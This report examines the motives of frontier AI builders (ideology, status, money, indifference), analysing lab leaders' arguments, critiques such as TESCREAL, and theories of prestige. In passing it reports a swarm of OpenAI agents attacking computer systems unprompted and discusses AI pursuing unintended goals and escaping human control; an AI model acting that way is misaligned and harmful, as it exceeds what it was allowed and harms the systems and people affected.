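# What motivates the people who build powerful AI: ideology, status, money or indifference

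## Who builds powerful AI, and what it means to ask about their motives

A handful of companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their long-standing goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Many of the labs' leaders and employees also say that such AI could lead to catastrophe. In May 2023 the chief executives of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the companies continued to build AI afterward.

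The warnings have since become more specific. In October 2026 Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, gives more than 10% within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Altman, who runs OpenAI, named two disasters to avoid: people lose control of AI, or one person, company or country uses it to gain enormous power. Paul Christiano,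 a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience that there is perhaps a 20% chance that, within a year, AI with goals its makers did not intend leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally.

Reporting on the lecture in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, Wilkins (2026) asked why researchers, if they believe this, don't "spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls". A few do leave. According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), an Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026, warning that the labs are "gambling with our lives". Most stay, and their leaders defend staying. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, asked for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but also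 called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Observers have attributed this combination to ideology, desire for status, the pursuit of money and power, indifference, and competition that leaves little room for individual character to matter. Nobody can test these explanations without first deciding whose motives they concern and what would count as evidence of a motive.

### The companies

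DeepMind came first, in London in 2010. Drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of co-founder Demis Hassabis, the writer Jasmine Sun said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that venture capitalists would not back scientists who had no product, no business plan and no wish to commercialise. Then Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund put in several million dollars, largely because he thought AGI was possible. Google bought the company in 2014. Hassabis ran it until August 2026, when he stepped down in a wider shake-up, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). He now chairs the lab and serves as chief scientist of Google's parent, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab day to day, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*.

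OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman, Brockman and Elon Musk among its founders. They said that not needing to make money would let them put the public's interest first. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, and much of the later argument about its leaders' sincerity stems from that change.

Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also contributed. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering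 in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. By the end of the month, its market value was about $1 trillion.

### Four groups

Portraits of the "tech elite" tend to run together four groups of people who do different things and may do them for different reasons.

Founders and chief executives decide whether a lab exists and how fast it moves. Some of them hold that power securely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the trust that Anthropic created to hold the company to its mission. They therefore can't blame shareholder pressure for their decisions as easily as the head of an ordinary listed company can.

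Researchers at the labs design, train and study the models. Few of them set company policy, but any of them can leave. Sun, who has interviewed lab researchers off the record, puts the pay packages that rivals offer the best of them at $100 million. Sun thinks so few people can do this work that their private beliefs strongly influence what the labs build.

Millions of people work in software, and almost none of them have trained a frontier model. Their culture can differ sharply from that of the labs. Sun told 80,000 Hours that "doomer" (someone who expects AI to end badly) is the lowest-status label in the world of startups and venture capital. The label carries less stigma at the frontier labs, because a good number of doomers work there. So a survey of programmers, or time spent among startup founders, is poor evidence about the people who train the models.

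Investors supply the money. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the $65 billion round that preceded Anthropic's listing, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Since November, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy shares too, with or without a view on whether AI could cause human extinction. But Nosek invested in DeepMind out of conviction, when most investors saw no business there, so investing in AI does not by itself reveal a person's motive.

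One person can belong to several groups. Amodei did research before he founded a company, and a researcher with shares in a lab is a small investor in it. A reader assessing any claim about the technology elite needs to know which of these people the author observed.

### Motive, justification and incentive

A motive is what moves a person to act. A justification is the reason the person gives. An incentive is a reward or penalty that comes with the act, whether or not the person responds to it.

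Amodei's own account shows how much justification, incentive and motive can differ. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that he has worked on AI for twelve years because it could greatly improve human life. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's answer is to build carefully and make companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". That is his justification, and his incentive is a founder's stake in one of the most valuable companies in the world. Neither reveals his motive. The justification may be the whole truth and the fortune a by-product, or he may have come to believe the justification because of the fortune. It is therefore a mistake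 to infer greed from the share price or benevolence from the essay.

In this report, an ideology is a shared set of beliefs, true or false, about how the world works and what ought to be done, which guides action. Status is standing in the eyes of people whose opinion one values, and intellectual prestige is status that comes from a reputation for exceptional intelligence. A researcher may care a great deal about what forty colleagues think and not at all about what newspapers say. Indifference is a lack of concern for how one's work affects other people. It differs from optimism, because someone who has examined the danger carefully, estimates its probability at one in ten thousand and continues the work may be badly wrong but is not indifferent.

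### The removal test

Most people act from several motives at once. Someone can become a surgeon to heal people, to earn well and to please a parent, and the last two motives don't make the first any less real. A useful way to judge how much each motive contributes is to ask how much less likely the act would have been without it.

Ines, an invented researcher, has just finished a doctorate and must choose between a frontier lab and a university. The lab offers many times the university's salary. Ines believes in the lab's mission, and her friends from graduate school, whose judgement she respects, would admire her for getting in. Suppose that, given all this, there is a 90% chance she joins.

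- Cut the salary to the university's level and leave the rest alone. The chance falls to 80%.
- Restore the salary and take away her belief in the mission. The chance falls to 30%.
- Restore the belief and give her friends who do not care where she works. The chance falls to 60%.

Belief accounts for 60 percentage points of Ines's choice, admiration for 30 and salary for 10. She would be wrong to say that money played no part, but a critic who attributed her choice only to pay would be much more wrong.

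The three drops add up to 100 points, although there were only 90 to lose, because her motives depend on one another. Her friends' admiration means more to her while she believes in the work, so removing the belief also makes the admiration less motivating. We therefore shouldn't expect to divide a real person's motivation neatly into separate amounts of ideology and vanity.

The test can also mislead. Suppose the salary, the belief or the friends would each have been enough for Ines to join. Then removing any one of them changes nothing, and it looks as though she joined for no reason. Removing the motives in pairs, and then all together, solves this problem. The answer also depends on which decision the test is applied to. Salary may explain little of why Ines joined but much of why she stays three years later, when she has doubts, a mortgage and shares she would forfeit by leaving early.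 The test covers only the reasons for her choice. If she declines, the lab may well hire the next candidate, which affects how much her choice matters to the world but not why she made it.

Indifference is the absence of a motive that might have held someone back, so it needs the test in reverse. We add concern for other people and ask whether the person would still act. If Ines would still join because she thinks joining helps, then indifference doesn't explain why she joins, even if she is a cold person.

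Nobody can rerun a real person's choice to see which motive mattered. Anthropic's founders were worried about safety when they left OpenAI, and by some accounts there was a personal quarrel as well. Former employees told Nolan that safety was the main reason, but their accounts don't establish whether the founders would have stayed if Altman and Amodei had got on, or whether the quarrel alone would have led seven people to leave. Most arguments about motives in this field lack the same kind of evidence.

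### Two kinds of cynicism

The debate about AI companies uses the word "cynical" in two senses. A cynic can be someone who believes that people act from self-interest whatever they profess, or someone who professes ideals without holding them. People who are cynical in the first sense will usually suspect others of being cynical in the second.

Outsiders often take the labs' talk of doom for marketing, as Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours observed in an interview with Sun. Qureshi also wondered whether some of the bleaker opinions heard in Silicon Valley are posturing. Sun conceded that there is hyperbole and irony in them, but had seen people change jobs because of beliefs that began as jokes. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) likens Altman's worry to a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, since Altman is in a position to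 do something about it. The gap between words and conduct is real, but it does not establish dishonesty, because a person who sincerely believes that someone worse would otherwise build the technology would behave in much the same way.

### Three kinds of evidence

The most plentiful evidence of motives is what people say in essays, interviews, surveys and official documents. Its main weakness is that people have reasons to make themselves look good, and they may not know their own motives. What they say also depends on their audience. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the company's risk disclosures the wildest in the history of such filings. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Mowshowitz found that the same filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company.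 Both can be right, since most of those words concern other risks. But a company must disclose serious risks to investors and also wants to sell them shares, so the prospectus is weak evidence, in either direction, of what anyone at Anthropic believes.

The second kind is private records, such as emails, diaries and messages. The writers did not expect outsiders to read them, so the records are less likely to have been shaped for the public. But most become public through lawsuits or leaks, so someone chose them for a purpose, and a few lines from a bad week can be taken to represent years of the writer's thinking. People also try to impress others in private, as founders do when they write to colleagues or prospective backers.

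The third kind is what people do at some sacrifice to themselves. Economists call an act a costly signal if someone without the motive in question would not make the sacrifice it requires. The weakness is that outsiders can easily misjudge the size of the sacrifice, as one Anthropic announcement shows. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The stated purpose is mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. In a race this close, these steps look expensive. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei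 quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate, comparing the wait to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. One morning's share price does not show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, since investors may have liked something else in the announcement, and a step can be too small to avert a danger and still be a sacrifice.

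Even an undisputed sacrifice rules out only some motives. If a researcher gives up a fortune to warn the public, money did not motivate that decision. The researcher may have acted out of conscience, or for the approval of friends who share the worry.

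## The view that ideology drives them

In May 2015, about half a year before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that became public largely through the lawsuit between the two men. Leaders of the labs have since set out the same reasoning at much greater length, in a charter and a series of essays. In steps, it goes:

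1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. How it turns out depends on who builds it.
3. We are more careful than our rivals.
4. So we should build it.

If ideology drives the labs, people there act because they believe something like this, and would act differently if they stopped believing it. Critics tend to think the real creed is older and stranger than these four lines, but the builders' own version is worth considering first, because if the argument is sound, their behaviour is much less puzzling.

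### "Someone will build it anyway"

In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and computing power. If one company declines to build it, he argued, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian governments would continue, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

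Some sceptics deny that these companies can build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Newport argued this about Anthropic and OpenAI in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Developments over the past year have weakened that position. AI now speeds up its own development, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's internal results point to progress fast enough for AI to take over more and more of the work of improving itself.

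A more serious objection is that people can build powerful AI but don't have to. Each lab cites the others as its reason to continue, so the labs partly create the inevitability they describe. In his 2015 email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman guessed that a new project could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. If so few people mattered so much, their choices could have changed the pace. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats inevitability as a story that technology "prophets" promote, along with the claim that only they can keep everyone safe. Amodei faults pessimists about AI for trusting clean-sounding stories about unprecedented situations, but his own claim that nobody could enforce a slowdown is such a story too.

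The labs reply that none of them can end the rivalry by leaving it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced a 2026 statement saying that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. That seems right about any single lab, but it depends on politics, which can change. In January Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable. By September, after AI progress had sped up and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, he was proposing one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already suggested in 2023 that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase their computing power. The premise still holds in a narrower form, that nobody can stop AI altogether, but this gives a lab less reason to hurry than the original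 did.

### "It depends on who builds it"

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the risks of AI depend on developers' choices and can become very small if they choose well. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it, and on whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

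But if nobody knows how to control such a system, a careful team may lose control of it just as a careless one would. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training will generalize to new situations. Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved these problems well enough to keep expanding its models responsibly at full speed for much longer. Defenders can answer that care only has to improve the odds of keeping control, and Pachocki does report that one of OpenAI's newer models, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But this answer holds only as long as the careful lab is willing to stop when its safety methods fall behind its models.

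If it matters this much who builds powerful AI, developers should welcome a careful rival's lead. OpenAI accepted this in its 2018 charter, where it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Few companies have promised in writing to help a competitor win, and people who cared only about their own place in history would have had little reason to consider it. But OpenAI decides which projects count as value-aligned, and it still competes with Anthropic.

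*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits the promise and presents a different choice, between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding that power in a decentralised way. Altman adds that no lab can ensure a good future alone. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* likewise says the future is safer if power is widely distributed. The 2015 email, by contrast, treated who got there first as the decisive question. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that Altman offers the public access to AGI but does not mention a variety of competing providers, and that the principles justify some of OpenAI's more unusual business decisions.

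### "We are more careful"

Altman wanted OpenAI to be an alternative to Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found a safer company. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Hagy (2023) reported that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build it. Each new company added a competitor. At most one of these founders can be running the most careful lab, but a founder who sincerely believes in his own caution would feel the same if he were wrong.

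Outsiders have some reason for doubt, at least about OpenAI. In its 2016 and 2017 filings, OpenAI described its goal as helping to build safe AI, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Fortune (2026) traced how the wording changed and quoted a critic, Ebrahim, who said that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's now explicitly mentions safety, which makes it hard to hold their boards to account for it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the company's restructuring, said that Altman had told Congress in 2023 that certain safeguards were important, and accused OpenAI of treating those same safeguards as obstacles in 2024. Anthropic has critics with inside knowledge too. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who accused the labs of gambling with people's lives, had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic and was referring to both companies, according to The Straits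 Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

Amodei replies that Anthropic's caution spreads to other companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He adds that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The mechanism is plausible, but the account comes from Anthropic's own chief executive. Since September, Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, which may let them check such claims. They can compare the labs only if the other labs let them in too.

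### "So we should build it"

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a new lab changes how the others behave. Suppose a group of rivals, on their own, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful lab joins them, whose own AI would carry a 10% risk and which has a one in three chance of finishing first.

- If the rivals carry on as before, the total risk falls to about 17%.
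- If the extra competitor makes them hurry, and their risk rises to 26%, the total is about 21%. The world would have been safer had the careful lab never opened.
- If its example makes them more careful, and their risk falls to 16%, the total is 14%.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Someone can accept that Anthropic is twice as careful as its rivals and still think it should not exist. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, though it also gives a lab more power to get the others to improve. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei affirms his commitment to racing and rules out trying much else.

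OpenAI's leaders have given two further reasons for building. In the charter, they wrote that advocating safety would not be enough and that the organisation had to be at the cutting edge to have influence. Pachocki recalls that around 2017 they concluded this required far more computing power than they had planned. In 2026, Pachocki thought the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people will need capable AI to protect them against other AI. Pachocki also warned against letting this become an excuse for recklessness, and called racing ahead at all costs absurd.

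All these reasons support leading the field, raising a great deal of money and hiring the best people, which an ambitious person would have wanted to do anyway. So we learn little about whether the argument motivates a leader from the fact that he endorses it. We would learn more from seeing what he does when a premise fails. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but so far it has not come to believe that.

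### Older creeds

Critics of the labs look further back for the ideology. In 1995, fifteen years before DeepMind was founded, the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron published the essay "The Californian Ideology". They argued that Silicon Valley had fused the counterculture's dislike of authority with the free-market right's dislike of government. The two were held together by a faith that information technology would liberate everyone, with entrepreneurs in charge and the state out of the way. According to the essay, believers overlooked how much public money had gone into computing and the internet, and how many Californians the boom had left poor.

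The essay partly describes the labs, especially their assumption that a private company may make a decision that affects all of humanity. It fits their politics less well. Amodei has asked for binding laws on frontier AI and for progressive taxation, and Altman wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI. Their sincerity is open to doubt. In *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (Greenberg, 2026), Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, says that many of the companies' lobbyists seem to be trying very hard to avoid regulation.

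The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres proposed a more specific ancestry in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in 2024. The acronym stands for seven movements:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to surpass the limits of the human body and mind.
- Extropianism: an optimistic, libertarian branch of transhumanism that began in the late 1980s and sought ever-increasing intelligence and lifespan.
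- Singularitarianism: machine intelligence will soon transform the world abruptly, and people should work to bring this about safely.
- Cosmism: in its modern form, the hope that humans will merge with machines and spread through space.
- Rationalism: an online community that tries to reason without bias, and in which many members have long worried about AI.
- Effective altruism: a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good.
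- Longtermism: because far more people may live in the future than are alive today, improving the long-run future is a moral priority.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of utopia, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and motivate much of the effort to build AGI. They add that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything, and they would prefer AI built for defined tasks. In *The AI Doomers*, the podcast host Gregory Warner gave a narrower genealogy, tracing both the ambition to build AGI and the fear of it to the Extropians.

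For *Empire of AI* (2025), a study of belief inside OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. Hao reports that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy at a retreat to represent an AI that had turned against its makers, and told colleagues that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. A researcher who was present told Hao that Sutskever and others expected AGI to bring about "a rapture". These interviews provide much more direct evidence of what people at the company believed than any genealogy of ideas, although the most vivid scenes involve only a few of them. Hao does not explain OpenAI by faith alone, and argues that the mission also helped it gather money, data and power. In 2020 Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* that OpenAI set pay partly by how well employees had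 absorbed its charter, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell from what employees say whether belief or money motivates them.

### Two creeds that disagree about risk

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He argued that technology and markets are the source of nearly all human progress, and that slowing AI will cause deaths. He called preventing an AI that would have saved someone "a form of murder", and listed existential risk and the precautionary principle among enemy ideas.

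Effective altruists also count the lives a choice will save or lose, but they arrived at nearly the opposite view of AI. Their doctrine is to look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected, and to ask what would happen if they did nothing. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, treated AI as a possible cause for donors. Musk had just given $10 million to the field, while MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, granted OpenAI $30 million and gained a seat on its board.

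Many early Anthropic employees came from effective altruism, where the question "what would happen without me?" leads easily to "better us than them". But the doctrine doesn't determine whether someone should work at a lab. Effective altruists who think Anthropic makes its rivals more careful have reason to join it, while those who think it makes its rivals hurry have reason to oppose it, and the movement includes both groups. Anthropic's leaders also don't embrace the label. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she does not identify with it. Her brother Dario complains of people who think about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and he rejects the argument, popular among rationalists, that powerful AI will inevitably seek control.

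### What ancestry can show

Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the modern idea of correlation, but people don't conclude that an economist who calculates a correlation is furthering eugenics. People adopt ideas without adopting the purposes of those who first held them, and often without knowing who those people were. Tracing ideas to their origins does not show that anyone at a lab holds the original beliefs, much less that they would act differently without them.

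The TESCREAL label also covers people who are working against one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and did more than anyone to create the rationalist community, wants governments to shut down the development of superintelligence, while Andreessen opposes any attempt to slow it. If the same beliefs can lead one person to build AGI and another to demand a worldwide ban, something other than those beliefs must explain the difference.

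Gebru and Torres reply that the optimists and the doomers are two wings of one movement, just as Protestants and Catholics were both Christians even when they fought wars with each other. Both wings believe that AGI is coming and that it will lead to paradise or extinction. On their account, this shared belief explains why anyone wants to build AGI rather than a better tool for reading X-rays. The critics can also point to the movement's role in funding AI companies. DeepMind's founders met their early backer, Peter Thiel of Founders Fund, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Jaan Tallinn, who has long funded work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first big funding round.

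Funding from believers is better evidence of ideology's influence than intellectual descent, because without that money the labs might have started years later or not at all. Both explain much less about the labs in 2026, when they no longer depend on believers for money and many of their employees may never have heard of cosmism.

### Beliefs that came before the money

Bourgon pointed out to Greenberg that many AI leaders wrote about superintelligence long before they were billionaires running AI companies, which suggests that they did not adopt their beliefs to justify their fortunes. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an online interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. Early in 2015, Altman described superhuman AI as probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence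 of humanity", a line that Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* later cited against his appeals for calm. That June, he said he would have the US government commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, as Galef (2015) reported in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*.

These dates are strong evidence against the idea that talk of doom began as marketing for today's products. They are weaker evidence that belief alone led anyone to found a company. Musk was already a billionaire in 2015, and Altman already ran Y Combinator, Silicon Valley's best-known investor in new startups. In the same interview in which Altman asked for the $100 billion, he joked that AI would probably end the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. His email to Musk proposed a nonprofit whose staff would earn "startup-like compensation". Belief and ambition were both present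 from the start. A decade later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer suggested that he looked like an incredibly ambitious young man positioning himself to build a transformative technology. Altman replied with a belief about AGI that he said he had held since before founding OpenAI.

The dates also support some parts of the builders' argument better than others. People wrote that AI was coming and that it was dangerous before they had labs, but they could believe their own lab was the careful one only after they had a lab or were planning one. That belief also flatters them most, so a reader who accepts their sincerity about the danger can still suspect wishful thinking about their own caution.

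Altman's emphasis has also shifted. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that the takeoff had started and that the least likely part of the work was done. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compared many of his statements to "hustles" or "pitches". By November 2026 he was again asking for limits on AI's capabilities. Someone selling a product might shift his tone like this, but so might someone who is both hopeful and fearful about AI and talks about whichever suits the occasion.

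### "Building God"

People at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area joke that AI researchers are "building God". Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff, has heard outsiders take this as proof that technologists who lost their religion are making a substitute. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, Balwit (2026) reports never having met anyone who means the joke literally. Balwit thinks the work came first and the religious questions followed, because people who spend their days on machine intelligence keep running into questions about what humans are and what comes after them. Balwit now attends churches and synagogues and prays, but has not heard an answer.

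Balwit works for one of these companies and describes a circle of friends, so the essay can't rule out that Sutskever and others hoped for something like a rapture. But it reverses the order of cause and effect that critics usually assume. Balwit also worried about pride, writing that nobody can do this work without some confidence in their own judgement, but that too much could be catastrophic.

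A sense of calling is common in Silicon Valley. Religion Watch's *Findings & Footnotes* (2022) describes *Work Pray Code*, in which the sociologist Carolyn Chen draws on long interviews with workers from the wider technology industry, most of whom had no part in building AGI. Chen found that work had taken over the role of religion for many of them.

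## The view that status drives them, and that intelligence is prized above other virtues

Ines, the hypothetical researcher, became less likely to join a lab once her friends stopped caring where she worked. They did not pay her and could not punish her, but she wanted them to think well of her.

In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed an explanation of why such opinions matter to people. They distinguished two routes to high status: dominance, in which a person gets deference by threatening others, and prestige, in which people defer freely to someone because they admire a skill and want to learn it. Once our ancestors depended on learned skills, they benefited from spending time near the best hunter, and learners offered attention, favours and praise in return for that access. People keep their distance from a dominant person but crowd around a prestigious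 one.

The head of a frontier lab has both dominance and prestige. He can fire people and decide which team gets computing power, but employees also read his essays because they want to. A new researcher has no such power over others, so if she seeks status, she is mostly seeking prestige.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists are rewarded with recognition from their peers. They give their discoveries away by publishing them and receive credit in return. Because the credit goes to whoever was first, Newton and Leibniz fought bitterly over who had invented calculus, although neither stood to make money from it. The same incentive gives AI researchers a reason to hurry even if they don't care about money. The first team to build AGI will be famous for it, and a team that builds it more carefully two years later probably won't be. AI researchers already win science's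 highest honours. Hassabis and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures.

Labs now keep many of their methods secret. If a researcher's best idea is a trade secret, only the colleagues who know about it can admire her for it, so their opinion matters more.

Curiosity can look like the desire for recognition, since both can keep people working late. We could tell them apart by asking whether a researcher would do the same work if nobody would ever know it was hers.

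Neither theory predicts what a group will admire. Critics of the technology elite say that it admires intelligence, and they tend to run together four claims:

- Intelligence determines a person's rank.
- It counts for more than honesty, kindness or prudence.
- It gives people authority on subjects outside their field.
- It makes people morally more valuable.

Members of a chess club rank each other by skill without thinking that the best player should govern or matters more than other people. Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not evidence for the others.

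### Does intelligence determine rank?

Maria Farrell (2023), in *Silicon Valley’s worldview is not just an ideology; it’s a personality disorder*, wrote that the Valley worships intelligence, which it defines narrowly as ability in mathematics and engineering. In her view, this also explains its fear of AI. If intelligence matters most, a more intelligent machine is the greatest threat imaginable, and a scramble for market share becomes a battle to save the species. Attention then moves from people whom technology harms now to people it might harm one day, and the builders of the machines appear to be the right people to protect those potential victims.

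Farrell has worked in technology for more than twenty years, but this essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber is a polemic with few cases a reader could check. It is mainly about famous investors and chief executives such as Musk, Thiel and Andreessen. The psychiatric diagnosis in its title, made from a distance, is poor evidence about any of them and no evidence about a researcher at Anthropic.

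The historian Quinn Slobodian traced the history of the idea in a 2023 New Statesman essay. The British sociologist Michael Young popularised the word "meritocracy" in 1958, in a satire about a society ruled by the cleverest people. In 1994 *The Bell Curve*, by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, sold more than 400,000 copies and introduced the term "cognitive elite", which they did not intend as a compliment. As the technology industry grew rich, its admirers began using the idea to congratulate themselves. Slobodian mentions LessWrong, the main rationalist website, where users reported implausibly high IQ scores. He thinks the belief reassures people who happened to be in the right place when interest rates were near zero, because it lets them attribute their success to genius. Surveys find that rich technologists tend to believe in merit, though that is not the same as believing in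 IQ.

Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham disagreed about what the Valley admires. In "Cities and Ambition" (2008), he proposed that each great city sends its residents a message about what to want. New York's message is that you should be richer, and the message in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is that you should be smarter. Silicon Valley respects intelligence, he wrote, but its message is "you should be more powerful". People there cared about Google's founders because they controlled Google, which affected practically everyone. A reply on the blog Infoproc, *Paul Graham on cities* (2008), objected that for many of the Valley's engineers the message is to build something cool, and that power is more a means than an end. On either view, people admire what someone has done with their intelligence more than the intelligence itself.

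Graham was comparing places he had lived in, and the Valley has changed since. *Silicon Valley's Reading List Reveals Its Political Ambitions*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell in Programmable Mutter, describes one change. Farrell's friend Aaron Swartz, who was in Y Combinator's first class, left San Francisco in 2006 partly because so few people there seemed interested in books. By 2024 technologists were debating a "Silicon Valley canon", for which Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, suggested 43 sources. Many were about startups, but others were biographies of Theodore Roosevelt, Musk, and Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York. Tanner Greer, a conservative writer who started the debate, thought founders could find models of honour in such books. Farrell thinks readers learn from them to define greatness as engineering skill and large-scale disruption.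 If he is right, the canon's heroes are people who change the world, and intelligence is only one of the qualities they need.

In Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley is an aristocratic culture*, Henry Farrell suggests that talking well about the right books can also help founders raise money, because it can persuade investors that they have the personal qualities investors look for. Greer joked that some technologists read just enough reviews to fool people into thinking they had read the book. A founder who shows off his learning at dinner may therefore want funding more than admiration. Farrell adds that most of the people he has met in the Valley sincerely care about ideas, though he admits they are an unusual sample.

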